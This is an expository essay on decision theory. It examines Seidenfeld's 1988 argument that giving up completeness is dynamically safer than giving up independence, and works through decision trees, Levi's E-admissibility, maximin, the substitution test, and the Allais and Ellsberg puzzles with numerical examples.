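# Whether Dropping Completeness Is Dynamically Safer Than Dropping Independence

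## Completeness, independence and choices made over time

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It prefers the option with the highest total. Such an agent can rank any two options, a property called completeness. Its preferences also satisfy independence, which means that its ranking of two options stays the same when a lottery mixes each of them with the same third option in the same proportion.

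Many theorists find at least one of these conditions too demanding, and since the 1980s they have argued about which one an agent can more safely drop. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Teddy Seidenfeld (1988) argued for dropping completeness, on the grounds that an agent without independence becomes incoherent over a sequence of choices, while an agent that follows the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule for incomplete preferences does not. According to the *Editors' Note* to the replies, the philosopher Edward McClennen would rather give up independence, and the economist Peter Hammond would give up neither.

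### The axioms

Completeness holds when, for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a person who must choose between an apple and an orange and cannot compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a weightier example, the choice between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people to reach the age of sixty. Whether a rational agent must have a ranking in such cases depends partly on what a preference is. If preferences are just patterns of choice, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. If they are judgements about which option is better, an agent may have no judgement, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill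 in the missing rankings without breaking any other rule.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them, and a small improvement to one option can show which is the case. If someone is indifferent between an apple and an orange, adding a penny to the apple makes them prefer the apple. If the penny leaves them as unable to choose as before, the two fruits are incomparable. Gustafsson more or less stipulates that incomparability resists small changes in this way. Otherwise, an agent with gaps in its preferences would behave just like an indifferent one, and completeness would make no practical difference.

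Transitivity requires an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, to rank X at least as high as Z. In Gustafsson's example of a violation, a new professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can lead the professor through three changes back to the original offer, $60 poorer. Seidenfeld uses "ordering" for completeness and transitivity together, but only completeness is in dispute here.

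Under independence, mixing the same chance of another outcome into two options must not change which one is preferred. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, so as not to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since both of these lotteries carry that risk. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so independence rules out this switch in preference.

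An expected utility maximizer satisfies all three axioms, for simple arithmetical reasons. Each option gets one number, and any two numbers stand in a definite order, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Now mix options X and Y with a third option Z, so that Z comes up with probability 1 − p in both cases. The Z terms cancel, and the gap between the two mixtures is

p × (expected utility of X − expected utility of Y).

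Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, shrinks the gap between their expected utilities but doesn't change which is higher. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore satisfies independence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and a further axiom, continuity, acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would not accept even the smallest chance of them.

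### Three rules for an agent with many probabilities

Expected utility theory assumes that the agent has one probability for each event, but the evidence often does not determine one. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Together these preferences violate independence, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins in both. The preferences make sense as caution about the unknown proportion, since red has a known chance of one third and black could have any chance from zero to two thirds.

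One way to model such an agent is with the set of all probability functions it considers plausible. Suppose the agent judges only that the probability of an event E lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and it has three options, with payoffs in units of utility. Bet A pays 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, bet B pays 0 if E occurs and 1 otherwise, and the third option pays 0.4 for certain. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane applied three decision rules to these options, and each rule gave a different answer.

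| Option | Expected utility across the set | Maximin | E-admissibility | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 0.25 to 0.75 | no | allowed | allowed |
| Bet B | 0.25 to 0.75 | no | allowed | allowed |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | allowed | no | allowed |

Maximin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set of plausible probabilities. A and B each score 0.25, so the sure 0.4 ranks highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares the rule to a game in which an opponent picks whichever plausible probability is worst for the agent.

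Under Levi's rule of E-admissibility, an agent may choose an option only if, on at least one probability function in the set, nothing else on the menu has a higher expected utility. A is best if the probability of E is above one half, B is best if it is below one half, and they tie at 0.5 if it is exactly one half. The better bet is therefore always worth at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best and the agent must take A or B.

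Under the unanimity rule, called maximality in the technical literature, the agent prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility on every function in the set, and it may choose any option unless it prefers another available option. A beats the sure 0.4 when the probability of E is above 0.4 and loses to it when the probability is below 0.4. B beats the sure 0.4 when the probability is below 0.6. No option beats another on every function, so the agent may choose any of the three.

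Maximin keeps completeness, since every option gets a single score, but gives up independence. A maximin agent prefers the sure 0.4 to A, whose worst-case value is 0.25. This preference reverses when a fair coin mixes each option with B. Half A and half B is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E, because one bet pays exactly when the other does not. Half the sure 0.4 and half B is worth only 0.325 in the worst case, when E has probability 0.75.

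Unanimity, by contrast, satisfies independence but not completeness. Mixing two options with a third shrinks the gap between them on every function in the set but never changes its sign, so independence holds. Completeness fails because A is better than B on some functions and worse on others. Adding 0.01 to A does not change this, because B is still far ahead if E has probability 0.25. The agent would prefer A only if the bonus were more than 0.5. A maximin agent, which values both bets at 0.25 and so is indifferent between them, would take A with the 0.01 bonus.

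Neither Levi's rule nor the unanimity rule requires completeness, but they disagree about the sure 0.4 because E-admissibility cannot be reduced to comparing options in pairs. Offered only A and the sure 0.4, the agent may take either, and the same goes for B and the sure 0.4. When all three are on the menu, Levi's rule excludes the sure 0.4, although neither bet beats it alone. A coin toss between the bets does beat it, since the toss is worth 0.5 whether or not E occurs. If that toss is also on the menu, the unanimity rule excludes the sure 0.4 as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Levi's condition as equivalent to a close relative of the unanimity rule whenever the agent's sets of functions are closed and convex (roughly, without gaps or missing edges). The set in this example is closed and convex, so the equivalence must also depend on having mixed options available. The difference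 matters for the wider dispute because Seidenfeld's 1988 argument is for Levi's proposal in particular, and a result about E-admissibility does not automatically carry over to every agent with incomplete preferences.

### Decision trees and three ways of choosing

So far the agent has made only one choice. To study a series of choices, theorists draw a decision tree. The agent picks a branch at each choice point, while an event outside the agent's control determines the branch at each chance point. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point the agent might reach by following the plan.

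Take a maximin agent and a tree with two choice points. At the start the agent can accept 0.45 for certain and stop, or it can let someone toss a fair coin. Heads gives it bet B. Tails brings it to a second choice, between bet A and a sure 0.4. The coin has nothing to do with E, so the probability of E still lies between 0.25 and 0.75 after it lands. The agent has three plans, and averaging over the coin gives these values:

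| Plan | Value if E | Value if not E | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Toss, and on tails take A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss, and on tails take the sure 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.325 |

At first, the agent most prefers to toss the coin and then take A. But if the coin lands tails, A on its own scores 0.25, so the agent prefers the sure 0.4.

A naive agent ignores this. It picks the plan that looks best at the start, tosses the coin, and takes the sure 0.4 on tails. In effect, it has turned down 0.45 and followed a plan worth 0.325. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end of the tree. It predicts that it would take the sure 0.4 on tails, which makes tossing worth 0.325, so it stops with 0.45. A resolute agent tosses the coin and takes A on tails because that was the plan, even though it would have taken the sure 0.4 if offered the same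 two options with no earlier plan.

The usual illustration of these approaches is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home, and has himself tied to the mast because he foresees that their song will make him want to stay. The maximin agent in the coin toss differs from Ulysses because its preferences don't change and it uses the same rule throughout. Its trouble arises because the rule violates independence. B makes A attractive as part of a mixture, but B is no longer available once the coin has landed tails.

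Whether B should still count at that point is a question about separability, the principle that what an agent chooses at a point in a tree depends only on what can still happen from there. (Some authors call it consequentialism, but it has little to do with the ethical theory of that name.) Naive and sophisticated agents both respect separability at the second choice, where they consider only A and the sure 0.4. The resolute agent violates it, because its reason for taking A lies on a branch it can no longer reach.

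Gustafsson defends separability by treating a lost opportunity as a sunk cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related difficulty for resolute choice. If a preference takes into account everything the agent cares about, it is hard to say what choosing against it would mean. The entry allows that McClennen and other defenders of resolute choice may read the trees differently, so that at later "choice points" the agent is no longer free to follow the preferences it has then. On that reading, the two camps would partly be discussing different problems.

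### Four meanings of dynamic safety

Theorists often rely on different standards when they judge whether an agent copes well with choices over time. They use at least four, and an agent can meet one and fail another. Hammond's theorem is about carrying out plans. Seidenfeld's argument concerns what happens when one option replaces another that the agent ranks equal. Gustafsson asks whether an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept. Others look at how an agent treats free information.

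**Never ending with a dominated plan.** A plan is dominated if the agent, at the outset, strictly prefers another available plan. The naive agent in the coin tree ends with such a plan. The best-known failures of this kind are money pumps, in which an agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free. The naive agent's plan is not that bad, because it is worse only in some states of the world. It is worth less than 0.45 if E occurs and more if E does not.

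Much depends on what "available" means. The sophisticated agent settles for 0.45 while ranking another plan in the tree at 0.5. It can answer that the better plan was never available, because it knew it would not carry that plan out. Gustafsson considers this answer in the case of money pumps and is not persuaded, because the agent's own preferences prevent it from carrying out the better plan, and the argument is meant to test those preferences.

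In a weak sense, the sophisticated agent always carries out what it planned, because it adopts only plans that it expects to follow. Hammond's stricter standard requires that the agent be able to intend to complete whichever plan looks best at the start, and the sophisticated maximin agent fails to meet it.

For agents with sets of probabilities, *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) compares two ways of solving a tree: applying a decision rule once to the complete list of plans, or working back from the end and discarding plans along the way. Maximin fails a condition needed for the two to agree. In the coin tree, working backwards eliminates A at the second choice, so the plan that looked best is discarded before plans are compared at the start. E-admissibility and the unanimity rule meet all the conditions, provided that the lowest probability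 the set assigns to each event is above zero. This is a real but limited advantage for dropping completeness. As the paper notes, choosing a whole plan at the start requires the agent to adhere to it afterwards, and agreement between the two methods does not ensure that the agent will.

Seidenfeld's standard is the substitution test, which requires the set of acceptable plans to stay the same when an option at a later choice point is replaced with one the agent ranks equal. Suppose that tails in the coin tree brings only bet A. Tossing is then worth 0.5, so the maximin agent tosses. Now suppose that tails instead brings a sure 0.25, which the agent ranks equal to A. Tossing is then worth only 0.25 in the worst case, so the agent stops with 0.45 and fails the test. The test applies only to options the agent ranks equal, so it doesn't restrict swaps between incomparable options. Critics dispute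 whether failing it is a fault.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximizer who updates its probabilities in the standard way will never turn down free evidence that might bear on its decision. A maximin agent sometimes will. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E does not. The chance of winning is one half, so the agent prefers the bet to a sure 0.4. If the agent sees the coin before choosing, the bet becomes either a bet on E or a bet against E. The agent values each at 0.25, so it takes the sure 0.4 either way. Foreseeing this, it would pay almost 0.1 not to look. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such payments, arguing that what is rational for an agent's beliefs can differ from what is rational for its goals.

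Dropping completeness does not remove the difficulty. After seeing the coin, an agent that follows the unanimity rule finds the bet and the sure 0.4 incomparable and may take either. If it takes the sure 0.4 however the coin lands, it gives up a plan worth 0.5 under every probability in its set. Whether it would also accept a lower payoff to avoid seeing the coin depends on which option it expects to take.

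## The argument for giving up completeness and keeping independence

In the 1980s, most theorists who wanted to weaken expected utility theory gave up independence. Seidenfeld's essay opens with a list of them that includes Mark Machina, McClennen, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists behind prospect theory. They were often motivated by two puzzles, one from the economist Maurice Allais and the other from Ellsberg, in which many people make choices that violate independence but still seem reasonable. The *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy*, the journal that published the exchange, presents weakening ordering as the other main way to revise the theory. It adds that the stakes are high because economists use expected utility to judge whether public and private conduct is rational.

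Seidenfeld defends weakening ordering by arguing against every complete ranking that violates independence and in favour of Levi's rule. McClennen and Hammond replied in the same volume, and Seidenfeld answered both in a rejoinder.

### How equal options lead to different plans

The negative half concerns an agent whose ranking is complete, transitive, and continuous, where continuity means that small changes in probability never cause a jump in rank. If such an agent violates independence, it must rank some two options, X and Y, equally but rank them unequally once a lottery mixes each with some third option Z. Suppose it ranks the mixture of X and Z above the mixture of Y and Z. Because the ranking is continuous, some option W ranks between the two mixtures.

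These options fit into a tree with two choice points. At the first, the agent can take W and stop, or go on to a chance point that leads either to Z or to a second choice, between X and something clearly worse. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would take X at the second choice. Going on therefore amounts to the mixture of X and Z, which it prefers to W, so it goes on.

If Y replaces X and nothing else changes, the agent would take Y at the later choice, just as it would have taken X. But going on would now give the agent the mixture of Y and Z, which ranks below W, so the agent stops.

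The agent ranks Y exactly as good as X, yet exchanging one for the other makes the only acceptable plan unacceptable. Seidenfeld counts this as incoherence. The argument rests on the premise that a rational agent must pass the substitution test. An agent with a complete, continuous ranking can pass it in every tree only if it satisfies independence. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the premise to answer the complaint that it begs the question. Rabinowicz disputes the proof in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000).

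### When a mixture ranks above all its parts

The simplest example of the problem is a maximin agent that values bet A (on E) and bet B (against E) each the same as a sure 0.25. In each of two decision trees, the agent can either stop with a sure 0.4 or toss a fair coin. After the toss, it chooses between a bet and a sure 0.2 in one tree, and between a sure 0.25 and a sure 0.2 in the other.

| Tree | Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Lowest expected utility of tossing | Choice at the start |
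|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bets | A or 0.2 | B or 0.2 | 0.5 | Toss |
| With cash | 0.25 or 0.2 | 0.25 or 0.2 | 0.25 | Stop with 0.4 |

In the tree with bets, the agent would take A on heads and B on tails, which makes the toss worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E. In the tree with cash, the agent would take 0.25 on either heads or tails. Tossing is therefore better than the sure 0.4 in the tree with bets but worse in the tree with cash, although the trees differ only in options that the agent ranks equal.

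The bets are worth more together because A does badly if E is improbable and B does badly if E is probable. A maximin score records an option's lowest value but not which probability of E produces it. Two bets that offset each other therefore get the same individual scores as two that do badly together.

Suppose that after the toss the agent can choose between bet A and 0.25 in cash on heads, and between bet B and 0.25 in cash on tails. It is indifferent at each of these later choices, but at the start it prefers the plan of taking both bets, which is worth 0.5, to the other three plans, which are each worth 0.25. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice? (2010)* argues that the crux of Seidenfeld's argument is how to model future choices between such "indifferent" branches, and that this makes the argument much more persuasive than others had thought. If the agent might choose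 either option after the toss, it cannot count on the 0.5 when it decides whether to toss.

Breaking ties in favour of the bets doesn't help the agent if the cash is raised from 0.25 to 0.26, because there are then no ties. The agent strictly prefers the cash on both heads and tails, so tossing is worth 0.26 and it stops with 0.4. A plan worth 0.5 is still in the tree, but the agent's later preferences keep it from carrying that plan out.

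Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives a general method for turning equal rankings into strict ones. When two options rank equal but their mixtures with a third option do not, the method worsens the option with the better mixture by so little that its mixture still ranks higher. In the example, this means deducting 0.01 from every outcome of A. The agent now prefers a sure 0.25 to the reduced bet, but it values an even chance of the reduced bet and B at 0.495, and an even chance of the sure 0.25 and B at only 0.25. It therefore prefers the plan that includes the reduced bet before the coin lands, but prefers the sure 0.25 afterwards.

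This method needs more premises than the substitution test. Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference remains when the preferred option is made worse by a small enough amount, that better outcomes at the same probabilities make a better prospect, and that preferences are transitive and complete. The completeness assumption rules out agents whose mixtures are incomparable. Gustafsson also observed in that paper that this kind of argument does not seem able to establish completeness itself. If that is right, it supports Seidenfeld's view that sequences of choices give a reason against dropping independence but not against dropping completeness.

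### When a mixture ranks between its parts

Some rankings violate independence but never place a mixture above or below all its parts. The tree with bets and cash does not work against agents with these rankings, because they always rank a coin toss between two equally ranked options equal to both. The argument applies to these agents only if the tree includes a branch that leads to something better or worse than the options being exchanged.

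Weighted utility theory, which the economist Chew Soo Hong developed, is an example. It averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory does, but it lets some outcomes count for more than their probabilities. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, utility uᵢ and weight wᵢ, the value of a lottery is

(sum of pᵢ × wᵢ × uᵢ) ÷ (sum of pᵢ × wᵢ).

Suppose that a gold prize has utility 1, a silver prize 0.5 and no prize 0, and that silver has weight 2 while the others have weight 1. Silver for certain and an even chance of gold or nothing are both worth 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them. An even chance of silver or gold is worth 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Replacing the silver in that mixture with the gamble gives a three-in-four chance of gold, worth 0.75. The two mixtures therefore have different values, though both lie between 0.5 and 1, as they must.

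At the start, the agent chooses between a 70% chance of gold, worth 0.7, and a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets gold, and if it lands tails, the agent chooses between silver and nothing. Tossing is worth 0.67, so the agent takes the 70% chance. If the gamble replaces silver on tails, tossing is worth 0.75 and the agent tosses. The agent therefore fails the substitution test even though it ranks every mixture between its parts.

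Any complete, continuous ranking that violates independence either places some mixture outside the range of its parts or does not, so the two examples represent all the possibilities. In *Decisions Without Ordering*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) make the related claim that an agent needs independence to avoid a sequential form of Dutch Book. A Dutch Book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss.

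### Levi's case for suspended judgement

In *The paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, an essay first published in 1986, Levi (2012) connects his reasons for giving up completeness, which did not come from decision trees, to the view of inquiry held by the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. On this view, an inquirer should suspend judgement on disputed points until the inquiry resolves them. Levi applies this to judgements of probability and value as well as to beliefs. An agent that has not settled how probable E is, or how much one outcome matters compared with another, may have no settled view about which option has the higher expected utility.

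People can choose under such conditions while the inquiry is still open. Suppose two business partners must choose together between bets A and B. One thinks that E has probability 0.25 and the other thinks 0.75. If they average their probabilities, the bets become equal in expected value, and a bonus of 0.01 on A settles the choice. But one partner thinks B is better by half a unit, so the bonus gives that partner no reason to yield.

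Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, says Levi would treat the partners as a single agent whose set of probabilities includes both opinions and everything between them. If they also disagree about values, the agent has a set of utility functions too. The same standard of rationality then applies to groups and individuals. According to Seidenfeld, this also avoids a known difficulty with pooling, which is that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no satisfactory single probability and utility preserves the judgements they share.

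Levi also denied that a set of probabilities is just a rough report of an exact one. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) contrasts strict Bayesians, who think an agent always has a definite probability even if it can state it only imprecisely, with quasi-Bayesians, who think the judgement itself can be indeterminate. Seidenfeld's retrospective illustrates imprecision with someone who rounds a probability to five decimal places. That person still has to meet the standards for exact probabilities, so rounding that makes the numbers inconsistent is an error. An agent with an indeterminate probability has not failed to measure anything and is held to different standards.

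E-admissibility supplies those standards. When values are unsettled too, an option must be best on at least one pairing of a probability function with a utility function. Levi takes the sets of these functions to be convex, so they include every weighted average of their members. The rule can therefore allow a compromise that neither partner would choose alone. If the partners could also take a sure 0.6, it would be the best option only if the probability of E were between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither partner believes the probability is in that range, but the combined agent may take the sure 0.6.

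Seidenfeld later disagreed with Levi on this point. In their work on choice rules, Seidenfeld and colleagues allow sets of probability functions with gaps, partly to handle agents who are sure that two events are unrelated. Averaging two probability functions that treat the events as unrelated can produce one that links them, and information about one event can then seem valuable for a decision that depends only on the other. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld (2021)* takes up a related idea and suggests that it might support E-admissibility. "Independence" in that title means that one event is irrelevant to another, not the axiom about mixtures.

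### Security and the choices of Ellsberg and Allais

More than one option is often E-admissible. Levi adds a second tier, in which the agent compares the E-admissible options by their security, meaning how badly each could turn out. An option that fails the first tier stays ruled out, however secure it is. In the choice between A, B and a sure 0.4, the sure amount is the most secure, but the agent is not permitted to take it because it is not E-admissible.

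Ellsberg's urn illustrates the two tiers. A bet on red is best if the chance of black is below one third, and a bet on black is best if it is above, so both pass the first tier. The lowest expected value of the bet on red is one third of the prize, while that of the bet on black is zero, so the agent chooses red on security. In the other pair of bets, "black or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third. Both again pass the first tier, and the agent chooses "black or yellow" on security. Ellsberg expected many people to make these same choices.

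*Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences (2007)* finds good reasons to use sets of probabilities in this problem, but argues that indeterminate probabilities only make the usual choices permissible. Levi needs security to explain why someone would definitely prefer one bet in each pair. He regards security as a harmless way to break ties, but the explanation depends on it here because E-admissibility alone would also permit the opposite choices.

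Allais's puzzle has known probabilities, so a set of probabilities cannot explain it. Gustafsson sets out the four gambles as follows.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No single utility function allows both preferences. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of v, and $5 million has a utility of 1. Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 only if v is greater than 0.10 + 0.89v, so v must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. Gamble 4 beats gamble 3 only if 0.10 is greater than 0.11v, so v must be below 10/11.

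Seidenfeld explains that, on Levi's approach, Allais's puzzle illustrates indeterminate value, as Ellsberg's illustrates indeterminate probability. Suppose the agent has not settled how much $1 million is worth to it compared with $5 million, so v ranges from 0.85 to 0.95. Each gamble is then best in its pair for some value of v, so all four pass the first tier. If security means the worst possible payoff, gamble 1, which guarantees $1 million, is more secure than gamble 2, which might pay nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 are equally secure, since both might pay nothing. The agent must therefore take gamble 1 but may take either gamble 3 or gamble 4, so Levi's theory permits the common pattern of 1 and 4 but does not require it.

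Security has to mean different things in the two puzzles. Every bet on Ellsberg's urn might pay nothing, so comparing worst payoffs can't separate them. For Allais's gambles, ranking them by lowest expected utility gives results that depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. It favours gambles 2 and 4 if the utility of $5 million is fixed at 1, and gambles 1 and 3 if the utility of $1 million is fixed at 1 instead, so neither scale produces the common pattern. An agent that wants to make the usual choices in both puzzles therefore needs a further reason for measuring security as it does in each.

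### Why Levi's rule passes the substitution test

The positive half of Seidenfeld's case depends on the fact that Levi's agent ranks two options equal only if they have the same expected utility on every probability function in its set. Bet A and a sure 0.25 do not meet this condition, because they have the same expected utility only if the probability of E is exactly 0.25, and A has the higher expected utility on every other function in the set. Bets A and B have the same expected utility only if that probability is 0.5. The agent is therefore not indifferent between any of the options that caused trouble for the maximin agent.

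Levi's agent makes different first choices in the two trees. With bets, tossing is worth 0.5 on every function, so the agent tosses. With cash, tossing is worth 0.25 on every function, so it stops with 0.4. The maximin agent makes the same choices, but Levi's agent never judged the cash to be as good as the bets, so its change of plan does not conflict with any of its judgements.

Options that Levi's agent does rank equal can replace each other safely. A sure 0.5 and a coin toss between A and B are an example, since both are worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E. On any one probability function, the expected utility of a plan that reaches a later choice is

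(probability of reaching the choice × expected utility of what the agent takes there) + (the contribution of the other branches).

Replacing the sure 0.5 with the coin toss changes neither term, so whichever plan was best on that function is still best. Since this holds for every function in the set, the same plans remain E-admissible. The same reasoning applies at the later choice, so the result does not depend on whether the agent compares whole plans or works backwards.

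One might object that this makes the test too easy, because an agent with a wide set of probabilities hardly ever ranks two options equal. One can reply that its judgements of difference are real, since a bonus of 0.01 on A would settle the choice between the bets for a maximin agent but not for this one.

In the second tier, if security means the worst payoff, the sure 0.5 is more secure than the coin toss between A and B, which might pay nothing. Suppose the agent must choose between one of these and a bet that pays 1.1 if E occurs and 0.1 otherwise. The bet's expected utility is between 0.35 and 0.85, so it passes the first tier in either case. On security, the agent then chooses the sure 0.5 over the bet, but the bet over the coin toss. To avoid failing the test here, Levi's agent must count two options as equal only if they match in both security and expected utility. Exchanging such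 options changes neither the expected utility nor the worst payoff of any plan.

### What remains of independence

The usual statement of independence compares options in pairs, so it does not fit E-admissibility directly. Seidenfeld and colleagues restate the axiom for whole menus. One menu is worse than another if none of its options is acceptable when the agent can choose from both menus. Independence then requires this relation to stay the same when a lottery mixes every option on both menus with the same third option.

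The sure 0.4, for example, is worse than the menu of A and B, because one of the bets is always worth at least 0.5. Mixing every option with an even chance of getting nothing reduces the sure amount to 0.2, but the better of the two bets is then worth at least 0.25, so the agent still rejects the sure amount. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind, which accepts exactly the options that are best on some function, satisfies independence for menus, which maximin violates.

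They also give a reason to prefer E-admissibility to the unanimity rule. One of their axioms is that if the agent would reject an option when mixtures are available, it should also reject that option when they are not. The unanimity rule violates this axiom because it permits the sure 0.4 when the only alternatives are A and B, but rejects it once a coin toss between A and B is available. A theorem by the economist David Pearce supports the axiom: if an option is not best on any probability function, some mixture of the other options has a higher expected payoff in every state of the world. Here, any lottery that gives A a chance between 40% and 60%, and otherwise gives B, has a higher expected payoff than 0.4 whether or not E occurs. Someone who doubts that an unavailable lottery should count against an available option can still resist the axiom.

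An agent can also give up only completeness and keep independence in its familiar form, for pairs of options. Kadane and colleagues show that if the utilities are fixed and the agent can rank only some gambles, there is a set of probabilities such that a preferred gamble has the higher expected utility under every one of them. If the probabilities are fixed instead, a set of utilities plays the same role. These utilities may be lexicographic, meaning that they have several levels and a lower level matters only when the levels above it tie. The agent still averages over outcomes but no longer has a single number for each option.

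### How far the claim reaches

Seidenfeld's case against giving up independence is broader than his case for giving up completeness. He argues that, given continuity, for every agent that keeps ordering but gives up independence, there is some tree in which exchanging equally ranked options changes which plans are acceptable. His positive case covers only Levi's proposal, which the *Editors' Note* calls "one specific proposal", and holds that it does not lead to this kind of incoherence.

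Levi's agent passes the substitution test but may still not carry out the plan that looked best before a coin toss. If it is offered only bet A and a sure 0.4 after the toss, both options are E-admissible, and it takes the sure 0.4 on grounds of security, as a maximin agent would.

The result extends to the unanimity rule because the same arithmetic applies. If two options have the same expected utility on every function, swapping them changes no comparison between plans. But the result does not extend to every agent with incomplete preferences. An agent might be undecided between two maximin rankings, one with the probability of E between 0.25 and 0.75 and the other with it between 0.3 and 0.7, and prefer one option to another only when both rankings agree. This agent cannot compare A with a sure 0.28, because the sure 0.28 is better than A on the wider range and worse on the narrower one.

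A and B are tied on both rankings, however, so the agent is indifferent between the bets. A coin toss that brings A on heads and B on tails is worth 0.5 on either ranking, and the agent prefers it to a sure 0.4. If A replaces B on tails, the agent gets A either way, which is worth 0.25 on one ranking and 0.3 on the other, so it now prefers the sure 0.4. The agent still fails the test after giving up completeness because it has also given up independence.

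## Violating independence while foreseeing one's own later choices

An older objection to violating independence is that the agent makes plans, abandons them halfway and loses money as a result. Many theorists thought this was easy to answer because only naive agents suffer these losses, while sophisticated ones plan around them. Seidenfeld aimed the substitution test at sophisticated agents, so the case for dropping independence depends partly on what agents give up by planning ahead and on whether the test is fair.

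### Allais's choices in two stages

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the naive agent's trouble to two assumptions, separability and reduction. Under reduction, an agent ranks plans exactly as it would rank the single gambles they amount to. An agent that violates independence and accepts both assumptions will sometimes prefer one thing when it plans and another when it acts.

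Rabinowicz (1995) shows this with a version of Allais's puzzle in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (in Swedish). At the start, the agent can leave with a consolation prize or go on. If it goes on, it has an 89% chance of getting nothing and an 11% chance of reaching a second choice, where it can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

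Going on with the plan to take the million gives an 11% chance of $1 million. Going on with the plan to take the gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. Many people would prefer the 10% chance of $5 million, but would prefer a certain million to the gamble. These preferences violate independence, because the two plans are the certain million and the gamble, each mixed with the same 89% chance of nothing.

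Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits violations of independence. An agent following the theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent gives a chance less weight than its probability. Suppose that r(p) = p ÷ (2 − p), and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 87 and 100. A chance p of a single prize, and nothing otherwise, is then worth r(p) times the prize's utility.

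| Prospect | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 87 |
| The gamble (10/11 chance of $5 million) | 83.3 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 5.26 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 5.06 |

Suppose the consolation prize is an 11% chance of $1 million, decided by the same chance event, plus $10 whatever happens. A naive agent sees that going on and taking the gamble is worth 5.26, more than the consolation prize, so it goes on. If it reaches the second choice, it values the million at 87 and the gamble at only 83.3, so it takes the million. It ends up with $1 million if the 11% event occurs and nothing otherwise. It would have had $10 more in every state of the world if it had taken the consolation prize.

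A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would take the million at the second choice, so going on gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. Leaving offers the same chance and $10 more, so it leaves. It never starts a plan that it will abandon, even though it has the same preferences as the naive agent.

This agent rejects reduction as a general rule. If it could make one choice at the start and have a robot carry out the rest, it would go on and instruct the robot to take the gamble. But it will make the second choice itself, so it does not count that plan among its options. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists take rationality to require this kind of foresight. They argue that an agent may have good reason to reject both separability and reduction in some trees, if it cares about the distribution of chances as well as outcomes. For example, an official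 with one indivisible good to give might want both candidates to have an equal chance of getting it.

Some critics object to working backwards because the agent has to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Rabinowicz sets the problem aside, since it arises only in longer trees.

### What foresight costs

The sophisticated agent can still do worse than it needs to. Suppose the consolation prize is instead a 10% chance of $5 million, less a $10 fee that the agent pays whatever happens. Leaving then gives the agent the same prospect as going on and taking the gamble, minus $10. A sophisticated agent still leaves, because it expects that going on would end in an 11% chance of $1 million, which it likes less than leaving.

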